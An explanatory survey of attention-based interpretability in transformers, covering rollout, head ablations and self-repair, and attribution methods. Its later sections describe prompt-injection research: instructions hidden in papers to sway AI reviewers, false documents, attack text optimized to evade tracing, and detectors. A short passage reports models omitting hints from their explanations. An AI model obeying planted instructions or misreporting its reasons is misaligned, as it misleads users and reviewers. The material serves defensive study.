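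| Attention × gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

In the transformers, attention weights were barely better than random ones, and including the length of the vectors helped little. The gradient here is how much the prediction's score would rise if the attention weight increased slightly. Multiplying a weight of 0.6 by a gradient of −0.5 gives −0.3, and the negative sign correctly shows that the item counts against the prediction.

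The high failure rate for attention needs some qualification. The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small, so an item with almost no effect will fail about half the time. Ranking such an item first is still a fault in an explanation, but a different fault from highlighting strong evidence against the answer. The type of task may also explain part of the gap between the two groups of models, since attention failed about 40% of the time on image questions even in one of the simpler models.

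Liu and colleagues' breakdown suggests that the gradient's size matters as much as its sign, although they attribute the improvement from gradients largely to sign. On a set of Yelp reviews, attention failed on 31% of inputs, and attention multiplied by the gradient failed on 2%. The failure rate was 16% using only the gradient's sign and 15% using only its size. The size helps because it changes which item ranks first, so the top item is more likely to be one that the prediction depends on.

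Older measures of faithfulness did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the group of inputs on which explanations passed their test had nearly the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores as the group on which explanations failed. Both measures remove or keep many items at once, so a top-ranked item with the wrong sign hardly affects them.

The sign is especially important when the input contains misleading text. A head that attends to "The capital of Germany is Munich" may raise or lower the score of Munich. Qu and Gomes found both effects among heads that attend to irrelevant clauses in math problems.

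### From words to mixtures of words

A heat map labels each position with its original word, but every layer mixes in information from other words.

To measure the mixing in BERT, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly each position's vector responds to a small change in each input word, then converted these responses into shares. They used 408 sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens per pair. The median share of a position's original word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. By the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the original at 30% of positions.

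An equal division among 58 tokens would give each less than 2%, so the original word's 10.7% is a large share. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a linear map to convert each position's final vector back into the input vector of its word. The nearest match within the same text was the right word for 93% of tokens. A position in the last layer therefore usually still identifies its word, but attention to that position also draws on much of the word's context. This context came mostly from close neighbours, though distant words contributed more in the later layers.

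### Attention rollout

Inserted text can reach the last token through other words, and attention rollout tries to follow such routes back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, then combine this matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which represents the content that each position carries forward:

$$\text{rollout} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_L + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right)\cdots\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right)$$

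In the first layer of a hypothetical two-layer model, "Germany" gives 0.7 of its attention to "Munich" and 0.3 to itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the last token gives 0.6 to "Germany" and 0.4 to itself. The last token never attends to "Munich" directly, but rollout halves the two weights on the route through "Germany" and multiplies them, so "Munich" gets 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. "Germany" gets 0.195, and the last token gets the remaining 0.70.

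Rollout corrects only for mixing. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that it leaves out the value vectors, the output matrices, the feed-forward networks and the normalization steps between them. It also assumes that every position carries forward half of its content in every layer. Rollout has no signs, so the 0.105 for "Munich" could come from heads that promote the false answer or heads that suppress it. It also gives the same map whichever answer the model favours, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) observes for image models.

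One of Abnar and Zuidema's examples shows this limitation. Their small transformer had to predict whether the verb after a phrase beginning "the article on" and ending in "large systems" should be singular or plural. It correctly predicted singular, and changing "article" to "articles" reversed the answer. Rollout gave fairly high weights to both "article" and "systems", although the plural "systems" suggests the wrong verb form.

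Deep models create a further problem because multiplying many such matrices tends to make the rows of the product alike. Biccari and colleagues measure the largest difference between any two positions' rows on a scale from 0 to 1. The value for the whole rollout is at most the product of the individual layers' values. If each layer had a value of 0.8, the rollout's value would be at most 0.07 after 12 layers and less than 0.001 after 32. All positions would then have practically the same map, so the map would show almost nothing specific to the last token. In transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements, they found that rows did become more alike with depth. They use rollout to study how attention spreads, and explicitly do not treat it as a faithful explanation of predictions.

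In a language model that reads from left to right, each layer shifts more of rollout's weight to the first token, because that token can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias, and attention sinks make it severe. If every later position gives 70% of its attention to the start marker in each of 32 layers, rollout halves that figure and moves 35% of the remaining weight to the marker in each layer. The rest of the text ends up with 0.65³² of the weight, or about one millionth. Rescaling could make the rest of the map visible again, but rollout would still rank a marker that carries almost no information far above the evidence.

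Rollout has done poorly in recent comparisons. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), it scored 0.147 on a precision-recall measure for question answering, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.601 for the best method, which also builds on attention. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested rollout on models of gene activity, where a higher score means a more faithful explanation. Rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885 in three comparisons, while a method that traces relevance backward through the whole network scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140.

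Liu and colleagues tested rollout, which combines attention across layers, on models that answer questions about images. Rollout's top item had the wrong sign 43.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45.4% for attention in a single layer. Its ranking also correlated less with the measured effect of removing items, at 0.105 compared with 0.360 for single-layer attention.

The choice of summary can change an attention map almost completely. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can stand in for closed ones in explaining a prediction. Within the same models, rollout scores shared at most 5.4% of their variance with average or maximum attention. Between models, rollout scores shared a median of 86% of their variance, while the effects of removing words agreed much less. Part of the agreement in rollout scores may come from the drift toward the first token, which would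 produce similar maps in any left-to-right model.

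## Changing attention by hand and watching the output

Even corrected attention maps only describe a computation, so researchers also change attention directly and compare the outputs. In one 2026 study, raising attention to a whole class of words had almost no effect. In another from the same year, however, blocking certain connections fixed nearly half of the answers that distractors had made wrong.

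### More attention to function words

Articles, prepositions and punctuation marks may help a model keep track of context. These function words could collect information from the words around them, which later tokens could then use. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested this idea by adding a constant to the matching score of every function word, in every layer and head. The largest constant was 2, which multiplies a word's exponential in the softmax formula by 7.4. At this setting, attention to function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, a Meta model from 2022, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table shows the effect on what the paper calls contextual degradation, where positive numbers mean improvement.

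| Model | Random seeds | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement, +0.33 at best |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse with every constant, by up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 on average at 10 to 30 tokens, −0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes how a model processes context but doesn't control it. Their experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. The paper's only percentage formula for degradation measures how far attention falls with distance, so it is unclear whether the experiment's figures measure the model's output at all. The paper tested fact retrieval separately, without the added constant.

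The size of the shift in attention is also uncertain. If a head gave function words 10% of its attention, adding 2 to their scores would raise that share to 45%, far more than a change of 16 or 24%. OPT's starting value in the check, 0.0113, equals its average for all tokens five positions back, so the check may not have isolated function words. Dangal and Shakya checked attention only at this short distance, and they acknowledge that attention sinks could have absorbed the change at 40 to 90 tokens. The apparent harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B looks more like noise than a real effect, because it comes from only two seeds and was largest with a constant of 0.1, the weakest they tried.

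### Fading attention and retrieval

The same study compared how quickly attention fades with distance and how well models retrieve facts. Each prompt contained four sentences of the same form about people with invented names, then a cue for one of them. The score is the share of 200 trials in which the right name ranked above the other three, so guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Fall in attention, 5 to 80 tokens back | Retrieval at 10 tokens | Retrieval at 80 tokens |
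|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya report that how fast attention fades does not predict retrieval, and they regard the comparison between LLaMA and OPT as their best evidence. But that comparison is evidence against their claim, because OPT's attention fades less than LLaMA's and OPT retrieves more facts. At both distances, all three models rank in retrieval in the order that the rate of fading would predict.

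A better argument for their view is that retrieval in LLaMA and OPT improved with distance while attention fell. But moving the right fact further away also changed the spacing between the facts, which could have made them easier to tell apart. GPT-2 scored below chance throughout, so its results are weak evidence about what limits retrieval. Three models are too few to establish a relation between fading attention and retrieval or to rule one out.

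### Distracting images and the question's text

A vision-language model turns each image into a series of tokens, which it processes together with the text. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added up to five irrelevant images to each of 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single images. They asked each question several times with the options in different positions, and counted it as correct only if the model answered correctly every time. With five irrelevant images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across five benchmarks fell from 70.7% to 51.4%.

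On a more lenient measure, which averages over the option orders, the distractors lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points, so finding the right image was not the model's main difficulty. Input length also explains little of the loss, since black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

Adding distractor images changed the attention of the question's tokens much more than that of the answer position, the last token of the prompt. With one distractor, 57 to 66% of the question tokens' attention to images went to the relevant image, depending on the benchmark. With five, that share was 23 to 39%. At the answer position, over 90% of attention went to text, and adding five distractors raised attention to all images only from 3.6% to 5.1%, so an attention map of that position would suggest that the distractors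 hardly mattered.

Huynh and colleagues then blocked selected connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28. They tested 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without distractors, and 4,118 that it answered correctly either way.

| Tokens that could no longer attend to the distractors | Broken answers repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| All other tokens | 56% | 5% |
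| All text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| Answer position only | 3% | 2% |

The second row amounts to about 1,090 repaired answers and 210 lost ones. When the model is asked where the wineglass is, for example, the word "wineglass" can pick up content from a distractor image in the middle layers. The answer position can then take in that content by attending to "wineglass", without attending to the distractor itself. Its map shows high attention to the question, which can look like concentration on the task even when the question's words carry distractor content. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the blocked range. Blocking the text's attention to distractors only from layer 18 onward repaired just 7% of broken answers, probably because the text had already picked up their content.

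The 47% doesn't measure the effect of intervening on the question's words alone, because that intervention also covered the answer options, the formatting instructions and the answer position. The 3% for the answer position shows that most of the benefit depended on blocking other text tokens, but it doesn't show which ones.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a different knockout in vision-language models. When the question came last, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. Punctuation and template tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content, so the answer position could still get it from them.

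Huynh and colleagues also tried a mask from earlier work that stops each image from attending to anything before it. It fixed 10% of the broken answers but made 57% of the correct ones wrong. The mask still lets the text attend to distractors, which was the attention that mattered most to block. Some of the damage may occur because the mask also stops the images, including the relevant one, from attending to the start marker, which serves as an attention sink.

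### A broad shift and a specific cut

These two results are compatible because the interventions change different things. Suppose a head puts 0.3 of its attention on function words, 0.2 on the evidence, 0.1 on a rival statement and 0.4 on other text.

| Intervention | Function words | Evidence | Rival statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Add 2 to function-word scores | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
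| Block the rival statement | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |

Adding the constant reduces attention to the evidence and the rival by the same proportion, so the evidence still gets twice as much as the rival. Blocking removes attention to the rival and leaves attention to the rest of the text in its original proportions. The constant also affects every head, so helpful changes in some heads and harmful changes in others can cancel out. Masking intrusion heads, which blocks only those heads' attention to the inserted text, also improved answers.

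A constant applied everywhere can still change the output if it favours tokens that carry the right information. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of edit in Llama-3-8B, but for the tokens of an instruction. Success at expressing a requested emotion rose from 69% to 88%, and at adopting a persona from 86% to 93%. Accuracy on general questions stayed at 62.5%. The null results for function words therefore don't show that attention has no causal effect. Attending to the right position also doesn't help if the content there is wrong, which may be why restoring clean attention over misspelled words lowered accuracy.

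Editing the value vectors avoids some side effects of editing attention. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that raising one attention score lowers every other token's weight through the softmax, while scaling a value vector changes only that token's contribution to the head. In heads where a conflicting user request had more influence than the system instruction, they strengthened the instruction's value vectors and weakened the request's. In one set of tests, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

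### Removing one head

Many knockout studies remove whole heads instead of individual connections, and a small programming error can make them remove something else. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The output matrix then combines all 12 sets into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to a token's running representation. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before this step removes the head. If the code instead sets 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after this step, it removes part of every head's contribution.

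In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in existing code and compared the two methods on all 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The two methods' estimates of each head's effect were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Blocking attention scores, as Huynh and colleagues did, avoids this particular error because each score belongs to one head.

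Accuracy can also hide the effect of a knockout. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the sequences right but answered none of a set of addition problems correctly. Its accuracy on addition could not fall any further, and its accuracy on the sequences could stay high even if it became much less confident, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer. Removing the five most important heads one at a time lowered this log-probability by an average of 0.41 on new sequences, which divides the probability by about 1.5, and by about 0.27 on the addition problems. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen no effect on addition and might have concluded that these heads were specific to copying.

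To judge whether a drop of 0.41 is large, Huang compared it with the effect of removing 1,000 random sets of five heads. The five original heads were chosen on one half of the sequences and tested on the other half. The random sets lowered the log-probability by 0.03 on average, and sets from the same layers lowered it by 0.05. None of the random sets lowered it as much as the chosen heads did. But the evidence that the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for addition was weak (*p* = 0.078), and it became weaker in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). The heads clearly affect copying in GPT-2 small, but they may be important for many tasks. Some of the effect may also come from the general disruption of setting a head to zero.

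Studies of single connections can use matched controls too. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) examined heads that link an item to its associated cultural identity. The researchers blocked that link and, as a control, the link between the same item and an unrelated identity. Huynh and colleagues had no control that matched the number of connections blocked. Blocking all the text after the images cuts many more connections than blocking one position, which could account for some of the gap between 47% and 3%. However, few correct answers were lost under the larger block, which suggests that it did not simply disrupt the model.

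The choice of test questions also limits what a knockout can show. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of audio models, ran its knockouts mainly on examples that the model solved reliably. Accuracy on such examples can only fall, so they can show which connections a model needs but not which ones mislead it. Huynh and colleagues included questions that the model got wrong because of distractors, which let them see when a knockout restored the correct answer.

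### Apparent self-repair

Removing a head may have little effect because other parts of the model make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. A standard example is the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the right name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

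Gong and colleagues regard the backups as dormant components that become active when the name movers fail. To find the backups, they measured each head's effect with and then without the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup outranked another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Earlier work had found several kinds of compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguished backup heads from negative heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced another part of the effect to normalization, which rescales the running representation when a head's output disappears, and found self-repair too noisy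 to summarize easily.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model. Removing the signal releases this opposition, and nothing has to switch on. They tested the idea on true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, by adjusting the signal gradually instead of deleting it:

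$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *E* is a component's contribution to the right answer's lead. The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it favours the wrong answer. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements gives *E* = −1.06 at λ = 1 and −0.33 at λ = 0. Deleting the signal would therefore make this neuron appear to contribute 0.73 toward a repair, although it follows the same rule throughout.

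Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The straight lines also predicted intermediate strengths fairly well, but curves fitted them better, so the formula is only an approximation. The main experiment covers one type of question and one answer token.

In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. A known negative head was the strongest, with a γ of −0.89. The backup heads that followed the formula had γ between −0.02 and −0.13, and two others did not measurably respond. The counterweight account fits the negative head well, but this test is less decisive about whether the backup heads are dormant.

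Ahmad and colleagues also show that common ways of removing a head differ in strength from prompt to prompt. Replacing a name mover's output with its average, which is meant to neutralize the head, put 40% of the prompt pairs outside the range between the intact signal and its reverse for one name mover, compared with 8% for another. Two knockout studies can therefore disagree about a head partly because they changed it by different amounts.

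On either account of self-repair, a small effect, such as the 3% that Huynh and colleagues found for the answer position, is much weaker evidence than a large one that exceeds matched controls on new data. If distracting content reaches the answer position both directly from the distractors and through the rest of the text, blocking only the direct route will change few answers. Huynh and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which only the answer position can attend to the distractors, so 3% may understate how much the direct route matters.

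## Tracing an output back to inserted text

Knockout studies can need thousands of runs to locate the heads that carry a distractor's effect. Someone investigating a bad answer often just wants to know which passage of the input produced it. Peer reviewers faced this question in 2025, after Nikkei reported that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers for AI systems to review them favourably.

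*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to find planted instructions and false documents that lead the model to an attacker's chosen answer. It divides the input into retrieved documents or 100-word segments, then scores each one by the attention it receives from the output tokens. On an 18,350-word paper with a hidden instruction, it took 36 seconds and ranked the segment containing the instruction first.

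### Why attention scatters

The simplest score is the average attention weight over all heads, all layers and all tokens of the passage. This average is noisy because a few tokens in a passage, often periods, receive most of the attention, and the weights on the rest carry little information. AttnTrace therefore averages over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

Attention weights are also a weaker guide when several passages support the same output, because the passages split the attention. In the first section's worked example, a token with a score of 6 received 0.75 of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens. If five passages each contain such a token, each of those tokens receives only 0.19, although any one of the passages might be enough to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the highest weight on any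 token of the false documents fell as they added more of these documents while keeping the input length fixed.

They also prove an upper limit on this highest weight. For *m* tokens that support the same output, it is

$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\,e^{-c\sqrt{m}}}$$

where *c* depends on the length of the query vector and on how much the tokens' keys differ. If the keys are identical, *c* is 0 and the limit is 1/*m*. The limit says little when the keys differ more. With *c* at 1, it never falls below about 0.70, and it rises back toward 1 as *m* grows. The measured decline is therefore better evidence of scattering than the proof.

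AttnTrace counters the scattering by repeating the calculation on 30 random subsets of the input, each containing 40% of the passages, and averaging the scores. If a subset contains two of the five matching tokens and 40% of the filler, each matching token receives 0.47 of the attention instead of 0.19.

Removing other text can't improve the ranking within a single head if the matching scores stay fixed, because the ratio between any two remaining weights doesn't change. It can help when the method averages over many heads. The weights on the false documents rise sharply in a head that attends to them, while the weights on ordinary passages barely change in a head that attends mostly to a sink.

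The averaging also adds some noise, because a passage scores zero in every subset that leaves it out. A passage appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average but could easily appear in 9 or 15, which would change its score by a quarter. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this effect.

### Accuracy and cost

The table compares AttnTrace with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of the five top-ranked passages that contained planted text. The planted instructions were in long inputs from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset, and the false documents were among search results for HotpotQA.

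| Method | Precision, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| TracLLM, a search that combines several removal tests | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Each passage removed in turn | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
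| Asking the model for citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

Removing one passage at a time did very badly at tracing the answer to planted passages, because the remaining ones still led the model to the same answer. AttnTrace avoids this problem and ran 17 to 19 times faster than TracLLM, the strongest earlier method.

For planted instructions, however, testing each passage separately was about five times faster than AttnTrace, and its precision was only 1 to 5 points lower on three datasets. With false documents, AttnTrace led by 9 to 18 points. Testing passages separately can also miss text that works only in combination. When two planted passages acted together, AttnTrace found 98 to 99% of them, compared with 91 to 98% for TracLLM.

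Wang and colleagues also optimized planted text to produce the attacker's answer while receiving as little of the model's attention as possible. AttnTrace still ranked this text first every time the attack succeeded. Pruthi and colleagues had hidden a model's reliance on certain words, but they controlled its training, whereas this attacker could change only the text. Wang and colleagues ran their test on one dataset, with one planted passage per input.

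Asking the model what influenced its output is fast but unreliable, and not only for citations. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When a hint changed the model's answer and they asked it to explain the answer, it often didn't mention the hint. Its explanations became more faithful when they steered its attention toward words that a separate tracing method had identified, so the remedy requires a reliable tracing method.

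### Learning which heads to trust

AttnTrace weights every attention head equally, although some heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the field goals in a football report. One head attends to the three distances that the answer mentions, while others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gives the highest score to an arbitrary token.

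Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient *θ* for each head and scores a passage by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h} \theta_h \times (\text{attention from head } h \text{ to the passage})$$

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples, with 32 random deletions in each. Each deletion removes any given token of the source text with a probability of one half. AT2 then uses the coefficients that best predict how these deletions change the probability of the original output. Learning them takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but tracing a new output afterwards takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 performed about as well as a method that needs many deletions for each new output, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly.

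AT2's coefficients can be negative, which partly makes up for attention weights having no sign. But each head has only one coefficient, so AT2 can't represent a head that supports the output in one text and opposes it in another.

Learned coefficients also may not suit a new task. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AT2 was more precise than average attention at finding planted instructions (0.86 to 0.95 versus 0.72 to 0.81) but less precise at finding false documents (0.60 to 0.66 versus 0.75 to 0.87).

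Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found a similar problem in detecting whether an input contains a planted instruction. They tested Attention Tracker, which looks for heads whose attention shifts from the user's task to the other text. They measured how often it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over five models, Attention Tracker scored 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, which contains long outputs from software tools.

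Kawasaki and Lee then learned a weight for each head. On AgentDojo, this raised the score to 0.94 when the training examples also came from AgentDojo, but only to 0.62–0.65 when they came from elsewhere. In one model, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's task during an AgentDojo attack, the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes. The AgentDojo data had only 51 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

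Narrowing a long input first can help a detector miss fewer attacks. In long MuSiQue inputs, Attention Tracker missed 64% of the successful attacks that used a basic planted instruction. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it missed 21%.

### Attention that persists across layers

The Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), from *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, needs no training. It takes the largest weight that any head in a layer gives a token, then multiplies across layers:

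$$C_i = \prod_{l}\left(0.8\,\max_h a_{i}^{(l,h)} + 0.2\right)$$

The 0.2 keeps the product from falling to zero when a token gets no attention in one layer. MACS gives steady attention a higher score than a single peak. Over three layers, a token whose largest weight is always 0.5 scores 0.6³, or 0.22, while a token with a weight of 0.9 in one layer and zero in the others scores only 0.04.

MACS scored 0.601 in the comparison where rollout scored 0.147. AttnLRP, which traces relevance backward through the network, scored 0.565. This measure checks whether a method highlights the correct answer in the text, using the output step where it does so best, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. When the researchers instead masked tokens and compared the effect on the output, MACS and AttnLRP scored about the same (0.315 and 0.323). MACS slowed the model by 23%, compared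 with 53% for AttnLRP.

The comparison excluded special tokens. This matters because MACS would give a very high score to an attention sink that receives a large weight in every layer, even if the heads took almost nothing from it.

### Deletion and retention tests

Researchers usually judge such rankings by the two erasure tests from the first section, comprehensiveness (deleting the top-ranked text) and sufficiency (keeping only that text). If *s* is the probability of the original output, one version of each measure is

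$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(\text{all}) - s(\text{all but top})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{s(\text{top only}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{all}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) give the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. If the probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and 0.50 with no text, sufficiency is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

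Deleting a passage and keeping only that passage are two measures that can disagree about its importance when the input contains redundant passages. If either of two passages is enough to produce an answer, deleting the top-ranked one leaves the answer unchanged, and so does keeping only that one.

A sufficiency of 0.79 also means little if random words do equally well. ICE therefore compares the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest with 50 random sets of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on all 28 combinations of seven models and four English datasets. When they deleted all the other tokens, attention beat the random sets less than half the time in 4 combinations, and gradients did so in 14. Some of these 18 results were within one or two percentage points of 50%, so not all of them are clearly worse than chance.

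How well attention identifies the important tokens can depend on how the other tokens are removed. On an inference task, the tokens ranked highest by attention in Llama-3.2 beat 86% of random sets when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but only 43% when they replaced them with text from other examples. On long movie reviews, switching from deletion to replacement raised the figure from 71% to 92%. Deletion leaves fragments unlike ordinary text, and replacement can introduce competing content, so a ranking that does well under both has better support.

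Basu and Chakraborty also measured how well the highlighted words matched the words that people had marked as reasons. In three models, this match was almost uncorrelated with the share of random sets that the highlighted words beat (absolute correlation below 0.04). The result covers only one dataset, but it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that a plausible explanation need not be faithful.

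### Unequal amounts of retained text

Comparisons between methods can also be unfair if one method keeps more text than another. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in an existing measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On movie reviews, it kept an average of 8 words for one method and 80 for random scores. The random scores ranked second of the eight methods on sufficiency because so much of the review remained.

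Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Taking square roots, for example, turns scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The average rises from 0.28 to 0.47 and the order stays the same.

Huang and Chan used the corrected measures to test their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention and gradients. It multiplies how well a token matches the query by how much the token's value vector raises the output's logit. It then sets negative results to zero, so text that lowers the logit is left out of the map instead of appearing as support.

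Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness across five datasets in both models, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. In one model, it led the next method by only 0.003. In the other, it scored 0.919 against 0.768 for last-layer attention, but this lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, attention is slightly ahead, by 0.57 to 0.55.

No method was consistently best on sufficiency. The methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, so they were poor at picking out a few decisive words. Finding a planted passage is easier, because it is longer than a few words and often differs clearly from the surrounding text.

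### When to delete the passage as well

One model's attention weights can be enough to find a passage planted in another model's input. Users can't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues traced GPT-5's outputs with the attention of Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed the five top-ranked passages and ran GPT-5 again, the success rate of the planted instructions fell from 60% to zero.

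Llama's attention can't faithfully describe what happened inside GPT-5. It works here because it finds text that is likely to sway many models, and deleting that text provides the evidence that GPT-5 relied on it. In an investigation like this, attention is enough to shortlist passages, but a claim about the cause needs at least one more run without them.

That run should remove the suspected passages together, since removing them one at a time fails when they repeat one another. Removing them together doesn't show which of them mattered, though. Wang and colleagues planted three instructions in each input and removed five passages, so some of the removed text was probably harmless. Putting passages back one by one would narrow down the cause.

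Deletion can also miss a passage that the model used if the model had already learned the passage's content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on cybersecurity documents and compared how four deletion-based methods ranked passages before and after training. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical, and three of the methods tended to give lower scores after training.

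Trinh and colleagues count a low score as a failure when the passage supports the answer. But if the score is meant to measure whether the answer depended on the passage, a low score is correct when the model would have given the same answer without it. Such low scores should be less common with false documents, because a model is less likely to have learned their claims in training.

Attention weights are least reliable for ruling out a passage as a cause of the output. A passage may receive little attention because several others share its content, or because it influenced the output through other tokens. To rule it out, an investigator has to delete it and any passages that repeat it, then check that the output stays the same.
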